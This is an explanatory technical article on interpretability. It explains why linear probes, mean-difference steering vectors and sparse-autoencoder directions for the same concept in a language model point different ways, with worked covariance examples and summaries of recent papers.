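# Why probe, steering and dictionary directions for the same concept diverge

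## What it means to give a concept a direction

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, revises those lists layer by layer, and uses the final ones to predict the next word. Researchers studying the intermediate lists have found that a concept such as truthfulness, positive sentiment or the French language often seems to correspond to a direction in the space of possible lists. Lists for texts with the concept lie further along the direction than lists for texts without it, and moving the model's lists along the direction changes what the model writes. This idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

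A researcher can find such a direction by training a classifier, subtracting one average from another, looking for a vector that changes the model's behaviour, or training a second network to break the model's internal states into parts. These methods often produce different vectors for the same concept.

### Activations and labelled texts

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. At any depth, a token's vector is therefore its initial vector plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token position is an activation,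 written h.

An activation is a list of numbers, with 4,096 per token in the open model Llama-3.1-8B and 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B. No single number has to mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole activation space, rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So it makes sense to look for meaningful directions as well as meaningful individual numbers.

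To find a direction for a concept, a researcher usually starts with texts that have the concept and texts that lack it. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) use answers from the question set TruthfulQA, labelled true or false, and 2,000 Yelp reviews, half positive and half negative. They run each text through a model and keep the last token's activation at a layer a little under halfway up. This gives them one vector and one label per text.

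Once examples have been sorted into two sets, the concept is in practice whatever separates them, which may not be what the researcher had in mind. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) studies sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false beliefs. If only the sycophantic replies agreed with the user, a classifier could succeed by detecting agreement of any kind. The paper therefore uses a dataset in which 29% of the non-sycophantic replies agree with a user who is right.

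Whether a concept looks linear can also depend on how it is labeled. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers reached 62–75% accuracy when the stones were labeled "black" and "white", and 99% when they were labeled "mine" and "yours".

### Directions, dot products and spread

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, so that each text could be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. A vector is then an arrow from the origin, and its direction is where it points, regardless of its length. The vectors (1, 0) and (5, 0) have the same direction, while (−1, 0) points the opposite way.

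The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and adds the results. For (2, 1) and (1, 0) it is 2×1 + 1×0 = 2, which is how far the point (2, 1) extends along the horizontal axis. A dot product of zero means that the vectors are at right angles, or orthogonal. The cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for orthogonal ones and −1 for opposite ones. For the pair above it is 2/√5, or about 0.89.

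Claims that two methods gave different directions are usually based on a low cosine similarity between the directions, but what counts as low depends on the number of dimensions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random vectors almost always have a cosine close to zero, so a cosine of 0.3 is a much closer match there than it would be in two dimensions.

Plotted together, the activations of all the positive reviews form a cloud centred on their mean. The variance of the first number measures how widely the cloud spreads from left to right. The covariance of the two numbers measures whether they rise and fall together, and it is positive when the cloud stretches from bottom left to top right. The covariance matrix is a grid with the variances on the diagonal and the covariances elsewhere, and it can be used to calculate the cloud's spread along any direction. The within-class covariance,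 Σ_W, is a weighted average of the covariance matrices for the positive and negative reviews, each calculated around its own mean. It therefore describes the shape of the clouds but not the gap between them.

### Three claims under one name

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, noticed that researchers were using the hypothesis's name for at least three different ideas:

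- Reading: a weighted sum of the activation's entries predicts the concept. For instance, logistic regression can predict whether the model's output will be in French.
- Changing: adding a suitable vector to the activation changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.
- Direction: the concept corresponds to one line in the space. The step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman", and so on for every such pair.

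"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" compares three ideas of a concept's direction: as a subspace, as what a probe measures, and as what steering adds. The paper says it is "not clear a priori how these ideas relate to each other", then proves that they can be unified at a model's final layer, given a specially chosen inner product (a rule for measuring lengths and angles). The proof does not cover earlier layers, where most probing and steering takes place.

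In general, none of the three claims guarantees the others. For example, a concept can be readable without having a common direction. Suppose making one sentence true shifts its activation by (1, 5), and making another true shifts its activation by (1, −5). The first number rises by 1 in both cases, so a classifier that uses only that number can read the concept perfectly. But the two shifts have a cosine of −0.92, so they point in nearly opposite directions and do not lie along a common line.

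A direction that works for reading a concept may not work for changing it either, because the later layers may not use the numbers that the classifier relies on. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a published truth classifier for the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the classifier's weight vector into parts, and found that the parts with the most weight in the classifier overlapped only about 12% with those that most affected the model's output. Deleting shared parts flipped the output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for deleting the same number of parts that were important only in the classifier and 1% for deleting random parts.

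*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes a starker case. A classifier could detect a model's failures on medical material, but adding a fixed vector did not correct them. Across instances, the classifier's confidence was uncorrelated with the vector's effect (r = −0.002). A different vector might still have worked.

It is harder to demonstrate that a vector can steer a model even where the concept can't be read from its activations. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested six models on 12 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms or past tenses. The added vector was the difference between average activations with and without worked examples in the prompt. To read the activations, Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies the model's own final output step to an earlier layer, and checked whether the right answer was among the top ten tokens.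 In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the vector steered the model but the lens didn't find the answer at any layer. In 3, the lens found the answer but the vector didn't steer the model.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the lens is used to look for the answer, while Nadaf describes the vector as carrying something more like an instruction to perform the task. Also, when Nadaf replaced the lens with a small trained nonlinear network, the network recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases.

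In practice, being able to read a concept and being able to change it often go together. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses the logit lens to forecast which concepts an added vector can change and at which layer. It tests these forecasts on 24 concept families and five models. But success at changing a concept does not identify a unique direction for it. Nadaf cites work by Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that all induced the same behaviour in one model.

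Some concepts do not fit on a single line. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, by Engels, Michaud and colleagues, found that models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and that moving an activation around the circle changes the output predictably. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes part of this, finding little evidence that the points between neighbouring days mean anything, and describes the arrangement as seven separate spokes. On either account, "day of the week" takes up at least two dimensions, though "Tuesday" may well have its own direction.

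Chris Olah, who helped to popularise the hypothesis, responded to the circle in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Olah conceded that the earlier definition had combined the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. In Olah's view, the second claim is the one that matters and the one that successful probing and steering support.

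Even when a layer stores its concepts as an exact sum of vectors, it can still have too few dimensions for linear classifiers to read them all. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) considers activations that are such sums, with at most k of m possible concepts present at once. If any decoding method is allowed, on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover which concepts are present and how strongly, but giving every concept its own linear readout requires at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k).

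### Five vectors

Finding a probe direction requires activations labelled as with or without the concept. Training, usually by logistic regression, picks the weight vector w that makes the predicted labels match the given ones as closely as possible. The mean difference, Δμ, uses the same labelled activations but requires no training. It is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. A steering direction is a vector that moves the model's output toward the concept when added to h, so identifying one requires running the model and measuring its output. Researchers can train a vector for that effect, but more often they take one found by another method, typically the mean difference, and test whether it works.

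The encoder and decoder vectors both come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained on a large stock of unlabelled activations to rebuild each one from a few active entries of a large dictionary. The encoder vector's dot product with h determines how strongly one dictionary entry is active. Training adjusts this vector so that few entries are active at once and those few suffice to rebuild h. The decoder vector is what an active entry adds to the rebuilt version of h, and training adjusts it to bring that version close to the original. Because training uses no labels, someone has to decide afterwards which entry, if any, matches the concept.

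### Reading, adding and projecting out

Researchers can do three things with a vector. We can illustrate them by adding numbers to a two-dimensional example from Garg and colleagues. Suppose that being about a cat adds (1, 0) to a text's activation and being happy adds (1, 1). A happy text about a cat then has the activation h = (2, 1).

Reading a concept means computing the score w·h. With w = (1, −1), the score for "cat" is 1, and it stays at 1 if the text stops being happy, because (1, −1) is orthogonal to the happy vector. With w = (1, 0), the score is 2, because happiness raises it. Researchers often grade a set of scores by the AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling the length of w doesn't change it. Bajwa and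 Poesio prefer the AUROC to accuracy because accuracy requires a cut-off score, and no single cut-off is comparable across different kinds of probe.

Adding a vector v replaces h with h + αv, where the number α sets the strength. Adding (1, 0) to the example gives (3, 1). The cat score, read with (1, −1), rises to 2, and the happy score, read with (0, 1), stays at 1. Adding (1, −1) instead gives (3, 0), which raises the cat score to 3 but lowers the happy score to 0. So the vector that reads "cat" cleanly is a poor one to add. The vector's length also matters for addition, because a longer vector changes h more at the same α.

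Projecting out v removes the component of h along v, leaving h − (v·h / v·v)v. Researchers call this ablation when they use it to test whether behaviour changes. The length and sign of v don't affect the result. In the example, projecting out (1, 0) leaves (0, 1), where the cat score has overshot zero to −1. Projecting out (1, −1) leaves (1.5, 1.5), where the cat score is 0 but the happy score has risen to 1.5.

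Researchers often fit a vector for one of these operations and then use it for another. Sadeghi and Becker note that steering methods often reuse probe directions. Conversely, Li and colleagues introduced the mean difference in 2023 to steer models toward truth, and Marks and Tegmark later turned it into a classifier. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give an example from well-known work by Arditi and colleagues on how chat models refuse requests. Arditi and colleagues computed one mean difference, added it at full length in some experiments, and projected out its line in others. Both interventions worked, and Arditi and colleagues took both as evidence for a single "refusal direction", although only adding the vector depends on its length and sign.

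The reuse matters because monitoring a model for deception requires scores that rank deceptive texts above honest ones, while suppressing deception requires a push that changes the model's behaviour and little else. A high AUROC is no evidence that a direction provides such a push. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measure both each direction's AUROC on held-out texts and how far it moves the model's behaviour when they hold its side effect fixed. The side effect is the change the direction causes in next-token predictions on neutral sentences.

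## How covariance separates the probe from the mean difference

Logistic regression and the mean difference can give directions 40 or 60 degrees apart from the same labelled activations. Poor data can widen this gap, but some of it would remain even with unlimited examples and perfect labels. The mean difference depends only on the centres of the two classes, while the probe also depends on how the activations spread around those centres, which the within-class covariance Σ_W describes.

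### Two formulas

With μ₁ and μ₀ standing for the mean activations with and without the concept, the mean difference is

Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀.

Spread doesn't enter this formula. Two tight clouds and two wide, overlapping ones have the same Δμ if their centres match.

In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher published a formula that does take spread into account. Suppose someone reads activations along a direction w. On average, texts with the concept score higher than the others by w·Δμ. Within each class, the scores have a variance of wᵀΣ_W w (w as a row, times the matrix, times w as a column). Fisher's discriminant is the direction that makes the squared gap as large as possible relative to this variance. The solution is

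w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ,

where Σ_W⁻¹ is the inverse matrix, which undoes multiplication by Σ_W. Only the direction matters here, so any positive multiple of w will do equally well.

The inverse comes from whitening, which uses the matrix Σ_W^(−1/2) to stretch and squeeze the space until both clouds are round. In a round cloud the noise is the same in every direction, so the best direction to read along is the one with the largest gap between the means. This is the whitened mean difference, Σ_W^(−1/2)Δμ. Its dot product with a whitened activation, Σ_W^(−1/2)h, equals the dot product of Σ_W⁻¹Δμ with the original h. The probe is therefore also a mean difference, computed after whitening and then rewritten for use on unwhitened activations.

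### A worked example

Take activations with two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, and equal numbers of texts with and without the concept. Let the means be μ₁ = (1, 0) and μ₀ = (−1, 0), so that Δμ = (2, 0). The concept shifts h₁ and leaves the average of h₂ alone. Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8:

Σ_W = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]].

The inverse of this matrix is [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]] divided by 0.36. Multiplying it by (2, 0) gives w = (5.56, −4.44), which is 5.56 times (1, −0.8). The cosine between w and Δμ is 1/√1.64, or 0.78, so the angle between them is about 39 degrees.

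The best probe puts a weight of −0.8 on h₂, a coordinate that carries no concept signal, because h₂ predicts the noise in h₁. For each unit of h₂, h₁ is on average 0.8 higher than the concept alone would make it. Subtracting 0.8h₂ from h₁ removes the predictable part of the noise and leaves the signal intact.

A text that has the concept might have the activation (−0.5, −1.2). Its h₁ value alone puts it on the wrong side of zero. But h₂ is unusually low, which suggests that noise has lowered h₁ as well. Correcting for this noise gives a score of −0.5 + 0.96 = 0.46, which is on the right side.

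| | Reading along Δμ, with weights (1, 0) | Reading along w, with weights (1, −0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the mean scores | 2 | 2 |
| Variance of the scores within a class | 1 | 0.36 |
| Squared gap divided by variance | 4 | 11.1 |
| AUROC, for Gaussian clouds | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The AUROC is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. It follows from the gap and the variance, because the difference between the two scores has a mean of 2 and twice the variance of a single score.

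With the mean difference Δμ fixed at (2, 0), the angle between w and Δμ grows with the correlation between the coordinates. If the covariance were 0, w would point along Δμ and the AUROC would stay at 0.92. At 0.4, the angle is 22 degrees and the AUROC is 0.94. At 0.95, the angle is 44 degrees and the AUROC is above 0.999.

Much of this "noise" may be other concepts. In the earlier example about cats, being happy added (1, 1) to an activation. Suppose that happiness varies across texts with a variance of 0.8, whether or not they have the concept of interest, and that each coordinate also has its own random variance of 0.2. The covariance matrix is then the Σ_W above. One unit of happiness changes the score along Δμ by 1, but the score along (1, −0.8) by only 0.2. As the random variance of each coordinate shrinks towards zero, the best reader approaches (1, −1), the vector that ignored happiness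 in the earlier example.

If a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two are not at right angles, a trained logistic regression probe will turn away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the unrelated feature. It does this even if the feature has no correlation with truth in the dataset, so balancing the dataset doesn't prevent it. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) presents this as a weakness of logistic regression, but the turn is an improvement if the probe is only used to sort true statements from false ones.

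### Why no other reader does better

Fisher's criterion depends only on the clouds' means and covariances. Sadeghi and Becker note that if the clouds are Gaussian and share one covariance matrix, no score, linear or nonlinear, has a higher AUROC than the projection onto w.

The proof is short. The log-density of a Gaussian cloud at h is a constant minus ½(h − μ)ᵀΣ_W⁻¹(h − μ). To compare how likely h is under each class, subtract one log-density from the other. The term hᵀΣ_W⁻¹h appears in both and cancels, leaving

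log p₁(h) − log p₀(h) = w·h − ½w·(μ₁ + μ₀), with w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ.

The single number w·h now contains all the information in h about the label. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, ranking examples by this likelihood ratio gives the best possible trade-off between hits and false alarms at every cut-off, and therefore the highest possible AUROC.

Logistic regression leads to the same direction because it models the log-odds of the label as a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant. For these clouds, the true log-odds have that form, since they equal the expression above plus a constant for the relative sizes of the classes. With enough data, the fitted weights therefore converge to w. In the worked example, the log-odds are 5.56h₁ − 4.44h₂, which gives the text at (−0.5, −1.2) a 93% chance of having the concept. Based on h₁ alone, the chance would be 27%.

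*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives another argument for the tilt. Suppose two weight vectors produce the same mean scores for each class but different variances. In logistic regression, the likelihood rises with diminishing returns as a score moves further onto the correct side, so an overshoot raises it less than an equal undershoot lowers it. Noise in the score therefore lowers the expected likelihood, and the weight vector with the lower variance does better. In the example, (1, 0) and (1, −0.8) have the same mean scores but variances of 1 and 0.36, so training favours the tilted vector.

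These results assume that the two clouds have the same covariance matrix. If the matrices differ, the quadratic terms don't cancel, and the best decision boundary is curved rather than linear. The results also describe the direction a probe would converge to with unlimited data. A probe trained on few examples in thousands of dimensions can end up with a different direction.

### Filters and patterns

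Neuroscientists encountered the same problem before anyone probed large language models. They trained a linear classifier on brain recordings to distinguish two mental states, looked for the electrodes or brain regions with the largest weights, and concluded that those regions were involved. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, argued that this inference is invalid. In their example, a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut might remove tissue unrelated to the function in question and miss the tissue that matters.

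Their simplest example has two recording channels. The first picks up the signal of interest plus a strong heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, with weights (1, −1), so the channel that contains no signal gets a weight equal in size to the other's.

An uninformative channel can receive a larger weight than an informative one. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the within-class covariance is [[1.02, −0.30], [−0.30, 0.15]]. The optimal weights are proportional to (1, 2), about 63 degrees from the mean difference. The uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one, and the sign is positive this time because the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. This weighting raises the correlation between score and label from 0.83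 to 0.92.

Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector w a filter. It belongs to a backward model, s = w·h, which computes the signal s from the data h. A pattern, a, belongs to a forward model, h = a·s + noise, and shows how the signal appears in the data. A large entry in the pattern means that the signal is present in that channel, whereas a large entry in the filter may mean only that the channel helps to cancel noise. Because the two vectors have the same number of entries, it is easy to plot one and interpret it as the other.

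A filter has to amplify the signal and suppress everything else. If it only had to amplify the signal, the pattern itself would be the best choice. To suppress noise, the filter has to be as close to orthogonal as possible to the strongest noise sources. The final weights are a compromise between the two, and you can't tell from a single weight which purpose it serves.

Haufe and colleagues measured the consequences in simulations with 64 channels, where they knew the true pattern. The data were 10% signal, 60% a distractor that overlapped with the signal, and 30% random noise. Across 100 datasets, the weights of an unregularised classifier had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. A penalty that keeps the weights small raised this to 0.76, and one that keeps them few raised it to 0.65. The patterns computed from the same classifiers reached 0.96 to 0.99. The covariance of each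 channel with the label also reached this range. It requires no classifier and, for a two-valued label, is proportional to the mean difference.

Real recordings supported the same conclusion. Electrical activity from a small patch of brain should produce a smooth, predictable map across the scalp. For five rhythms in a resting person's EEG, maps from such a source correlated with the patterns at 0.96 to 0.98, but with the corresponding filters at only 0.27 to 0.56 at best. This test relies on the physics of the skull, which doesn't depend on how the patterns or filters were computed, and language models have no equally convenient standard.

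### Recovering the mean difference from the probe

A filter still contains enough information to reconstruct its pattern, provided that the covariance of the data is also available. Let Σ be the total covariance of the activations, calculated over all texts together without regard to their labels, and measure activations from their overall mean. Write the forward model as h = a·s + noise, where s = w·h is the probe's score and the noise is uncorrelated with s. Multiplying both sides by s and averaging makes the noise term vanish. The left side becomes the average of h(w·h), which is Σw, and the right side becomes a times the variance of s. Hence

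a = Σw / (wᵀΣw).

The denominator is a single number, so the pattern has the direction of Σw. This is Haufe and colleagues' result for a single signal.

For Fisher's discriminant, the pattern is the mean difference. The total covariance has a part from the spread within classes and a part from the gap between them. If π is the share of texts with the concept, then

Σ = Σ_W + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ,

where ΔμΔμᵀ is the matrix of all products of the entries of Δμ. Now multiply by w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ. The within-class part gives Σ_WΣ_W⁻¹Δμ, which is just Δμ. The part from the gap gives Δμ times the number π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ. Adding them produces the identity that Sadeghi and Becker use to relate the two vectors:

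Σw = (1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ)Δμ.

The expression in brackets is a positive number, so Σw always points exactly along Δμ.

In the worked example, π is one half, so the gap adds a quarter of [[4, 0], [0, 0]] to Σ_W, and Σ is [[2, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]. Multiplying Σ by (5.56, −4.44) gives 11.11 − 3.56 = 7.56 in the first coordinate and 4.44 − 4.44 = 0 in the second. The result, (7.56, 0), is 3.78 times Δμ and no longer contains the −0.8 that looked like evidence about h₂.

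The identity follows from algebra alone, so the clouds don't have to be Gaussian. It also works in reverse. Σ⁻¹Δμ is (1.47, −1.18), again a multiple of (1, −0.8), so inverting the total covariance gives the same direction as inverting the within-class covariance. Because calculating Σ takes no labels, someone who has a good probe but not its training labels could still estimate the pattern from unlabelled activations of the same kind.

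The probe has to be a good one, though. Suppose the researcher had used the weights (1, 0) to read the concept. Multiplying them by Σ gives (2, 0.8), which is not a multiple of Δμ. A score along (1, 0) still contains noise that it shares with h₂, so h₂ appears in the pattern even though the concept doesn't affect h₂. Haufe and colleagues warn more generally that if a filter extracts the signal badly, channels related only to noise will show up in the pattern.

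### When the two directions coincide

The probe direction, Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, and the mean difference, Δμ, point the same way exactly when Δμ is an eigenvector of Σ_W, a vector that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are the axes of the cloud. If the covariance is isotropic, the cloud is round and every direction is an axis, so the probe and the mean difference agree for any concept.

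The probe and the mean difference can coincide even when the covariance is not isotropic. In the worked example, the variance is 1.8 along (1, 1) and 0.2 along (1, −1), yet the two directions would coincide if the concept shifted activations along either axis. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is therefore too strict in stating that they coincide only in the isotropic case. Even when they coincide, the concept would not necessarily be easy to read. With a gap of length 2 between the means, the AUROC would be 0.85 for a concept along (1, 1) and above 0.999 for one along (1, −1).

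The probe direction w and the mean difference Δμ can differ even when the coordinates are uncorrelated. Suppose h₁ has variance 1, h₂ has variance 4 and their covariance is zero. If a concept shifts both by the same amount, Δμ is proportional to (1, 1), but w is proportional to (1, 0.25) because the probe gives less weight to the noisier coordinate.

The probe direction and the mean difference are always less than 90 degrees apart, because w·Δμ is positive whenever the classes have different means. How close they can get to 90 degrees depends on how elongated the cloud is. If the variance along its longest axis is κ times the variance along its shortest, the lowest possible cosine is 2√κ/(κ + 1). In the worked example, κ is 9, so the lowest possible cosine is 0.6, an angle of 53 degrees. It falls to about 0.2 when κ is 100 and 0.02, almost a right angle, when κ is 10,000. In the three language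 models that Sadeghi and Becker studied, probe directions adjusted for covariance had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference. Cosines that low need not mean that either method has failed.

We can confirm that covariance is responsible by removing it. Shuffling the values of h₁ among texts with the same label, while leaving h₂ in place, removes the link between the coordinates without changing their means or variances. In the worked example, Σ_W becomes the identity matrix, and a probe trained on the shuffled data would point along (1, 0).

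### The corrected mass-mean probe

Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probe is a classifier based on the mean difference, Δμ, and comes in two versions. The plain version passes the score Δμ·h through the logistic function to get a probability. The corrected version uses Δμᵀ Σ_W⁻¹h instead. They calculate the covariance Σ_W after subtracting each class's mean, so this version is Fisher's discriminant, as they point out. They also prove that logistic regression finds the same direction when both classes are Gaussian with equal covariance.

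The corrected probe stores the mean difference Δμ, the candidate for the truth direction, separately from the inverse covariance Σ_W⁻¹, which adjusts how that direction is read. Logistic regression returns only their product, and recovering Δμ from it requires knowing the covariance.

Marks and Tegmark tested probes on simple true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in. They used the probe with the covariance correction on held-out statements from the training dataset, and the uncorrected probe on every other dataset. Covariance depends on the texts it is computed from, so a correction that suits statements about cities may not suit statements about Spanish vocabulary.

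Suppose that, in the worked example, a new dataset has the same Δμ but the covariance of h₁ and h₂ is −0.8 instead of 0.8. Subtracting 0.8h₂ now adds noise instead of removing it, so the AUROC along (1, −0.8) falls from 0.99 to 0.80, while the AUROC along Δμ stays at 0.92. With a covariance of zero, the AUROC along (1, −0.8) would be 0.87, still lower than along Δμ. A probe's advantage over Δμ therefore depends on new data having a covariance similar to that of its training data.

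In practice, the plain version was about as accurate as logistic regression in the LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, but less accurate in the model with 7 billion. These accuracies are averages over datasets not used to train the probes.

### Toy experiments with a known direction

Pahde and colleagues study image classifiers, where researchers usually take a concept's direction from the weights of a linear classifier and often call it a concept activation vector. To compare filters and patterns, they simulated two-coordinate activations with a concept direction they had chosen. The concept added (1, 0), and Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every direction scattered the points.

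In one experiment they added further noise along a single line and rotated that line through an angle τ. The pattern, which they prove is equal to the mean difference for a two-valued label, stayed on the true direction throughout. The classifier's weights turned away from the noise. For a given weight on h₁, the score has the least variance when the relative weight on h₂ is minus the covariance of the coordinates divided by the variance of h₂. In this set-up that is

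−sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ).

Apart from the overall scale, the worked example is the same experiment with τ = 45° and σ² = 0.125, for which the formula gives −0.5/0.625 = −0.8. The formula gives zero at 0° and 90° because the noise then runs across or along the concept direction, which makes that direction an axis of the cloud.

The other experiment multiplied h₁ by 1,000. The concept direction and the mean difference both still lie along h₁. But in logistic regression without a penalty, the weight on h₁ becomes 1,000 times smaller, because that keeps the scores the same. This changes the direction of the weight vector unless the weight on h₂ is exactly zero, which it never quite is in a fitted classifier. For example, a weight vector of (1, 0.02) is about one degree off the concept direction. After the rescaling it becomes (0.001, 0.02), which is 87 degrees off, although the classifier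 makes the same predictions.

When the coordinates are correlated, rescaling one of them changes the angle between the probe and the mean difference, even without estimation error. Multiplying h₁ by 10 in the worked example changes Δμ to (20, 0) and makes w proportional to (1, −8), so the angle between them grows from 39 to 83 degrees. The AUROC along w is still 0.99. The cosine between a probe and a mean difference therefore depends partly on the units of the coordinates, or equivalently on the choice of inner product.

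The pattern's better results in these comparisons are unsurprising, because the simulated noise was independent of the label and averaging was bound to remove it. The experiments are more useful for showing how far a classifier's weights can stray while the classifier still works well.

Pahde and colleagues also examined trained image networks, using three sets of images with a controlled concept: skin lesions with an added timestamp, hand X-rays with raised brightness, and computer-generated birds with interchangeable parts. They took the difference between each image's activations with and without the concept as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, and on all three datasets, the pattern had a higher cosine with this direction than the weights of a support vector machine, another kind of linear classifier. The classifier's weights separated the images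 better, as the theory predicts. Rescaling the features before training brought the weights closer to the true direction, but not as close as the pattern.

This test favors the mean difference somewhat more than it appears to. It defines the true direction as the displacement that the concept causes, and a difference of means estimates the average displacement. Defining the direction as the one that best predicts the concept's presence would have reversed the ranking of the two methods.

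### Where a concept can be detected and where it is

Fel and colleagues at Goodfire associate the filter with "where the concept can be detected" and the pattern with where the concept is. They wanted to train models not to rely on an unwanted concept, so they needed the direction along which activations change when the concept changes. A probe could detect the concept even if it pointed in a different direction.

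The argument rests on a model in which activations are the sum of an intended concept along one direction, an unwanted concept along another, and noise, and on the assumption that the unwanted concept varies independently of everything else in the data used to estimate the direction. Under those conditions, the mean difference recovers the unwanted concept's direction, whatever the noise looks like. If a confound varies with the label, the mean difference also includes the confound's direction.

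The two directions also differ in erasure, which means removing a concept from the activations. Projecting w out of every activation in the worked example disables the original probe, but the class means still differ by (0.78, 0.98), and a new linear probe can detect the concept with an AUROC of 0.75. Projecting out Δμ instead leaves only h₂, whose mean is the same in both classes, so the best linear probe is at chance. Fel and colleagues prove more generally that subtracting a multiple of a single vector from each activation can remove all linearly readable information about a concept only if that vector lies along the pattern.

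They also describe the two vectors as points on one scale. For a unit direction v, let R² be the squared correlation between the score v·h and the label, and let V be the total variance of the activations along v. Fisher's discriminant maximises R², while the mean difference maximises R²V, which equals (v·Δμ)²/4 and is therefore largest when v points along Δμ. In the worked example, R² is 0.74 along w and 0.50 along Δμ, while V is 0.83 along w and 2 along Δμ, so the products are 0.61 and 1.00. The probe direction w separates the classes better, although activations vary less along it than along Δμ.

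Raising V to a power γ gives a continuous family of directions, known as continuum regression, that includes Fisher's discriminant at γ = 0 and the mean difference at γ = 1. As γ grows without limit, the direction approaches that of greatest total variance, which does not depend on the labels. In the worked example, increasing γ from 0 rotates the direction from 39 degrees on one side of Δμ, through Δμ, toward a limit 29 degrees on the other side.

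Fel and colleagues tested directions from this family on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually predicts the type of bird. They penalised a classifier for relying on the background along each direction, then measured its accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. The Fisher end did worst, at about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one, lower than with an ordinary logistic probe. Accuracy rose quickly with γ and levelled off between 1 and 2. The nonlinear classifier did about 1.5 percentage points better near γ = 1.5 than with the mean difference, and the linear one showed no gain. The mean difference was therefore a good choice in this test, but not the only one. Their practical reason for using it is that no other direction on that plateau has a closed formula.

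## How the two estimates go wrong on real data

The formulas for the mean difference and the probe direction use the true means and covariance of the activations, but researchers estimate these from a few hundred or a few thousand texts, in a space with thousands of dimensions. Estimation error can change the direction each method finds, as can any difference between the two sets of texts other than the concept.

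### Fewer texts than dimensions

With n labelled texts, the estimated covariance Σ_W can show variation along at most n − 2 independent directions. Sadeghi and Becker estimate their sentiment directions from 1,000 reviews. LLaMA-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, which leaves more than 3,000 directions along which reviews with the same label appear not to vary. Σ_W therefore has no inverse, and Fisher's formula can't be computed.

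Their remedy is to add the same amount of variance, λ, in every direction before inverting:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix. Along each axis of the cloud, this divides the matching component of Δμ by that axis's variance plus λ. If λ is far larger than any of the variances, all the components shrink by nearly the same factor, and w_λ points along Δμ. In the earlier worked example, with Δμ = (2, 0) and a covariance of 0.8, w_λ is proportional to (1 + λ, −0.8). Its angle from Δμ falls from 39 degrees at λ = 0 to 22 at λ = 1 and 4 at λ = 10.

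If Σ_W has an inverse, a small λ gives Fisher's discriminant. If it doesn't, the directions without measured variance dominate, because the formula divides by only λ there. As λ approaches zero, the resulting direction approaches that of the part of Δμ that is orthogonal to every difference between training texts with the same label. Along this direction, all the training texts with the concept get one score and all those without it get another. This perfect separation occurs only because there were too few texts to reveal the variation, so the scores of new texts will scatter.

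Braun (2025), *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, fitted Fisher directions and logistic probes to 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a chat model's behaviour. For the behaviours hardest to steer, the two classes could overlap heavily along the mean difference but hardly overlapped along the fitted directions. However, Braun measured this overlap on the same 1,000 activations used for fitting, in a 4,096-dimensional space. A linear boundary can separate 1,000 points in such a space under almost any labelling, including a random one, so the clean separation is weak evidence of how the model represents the behaviour.

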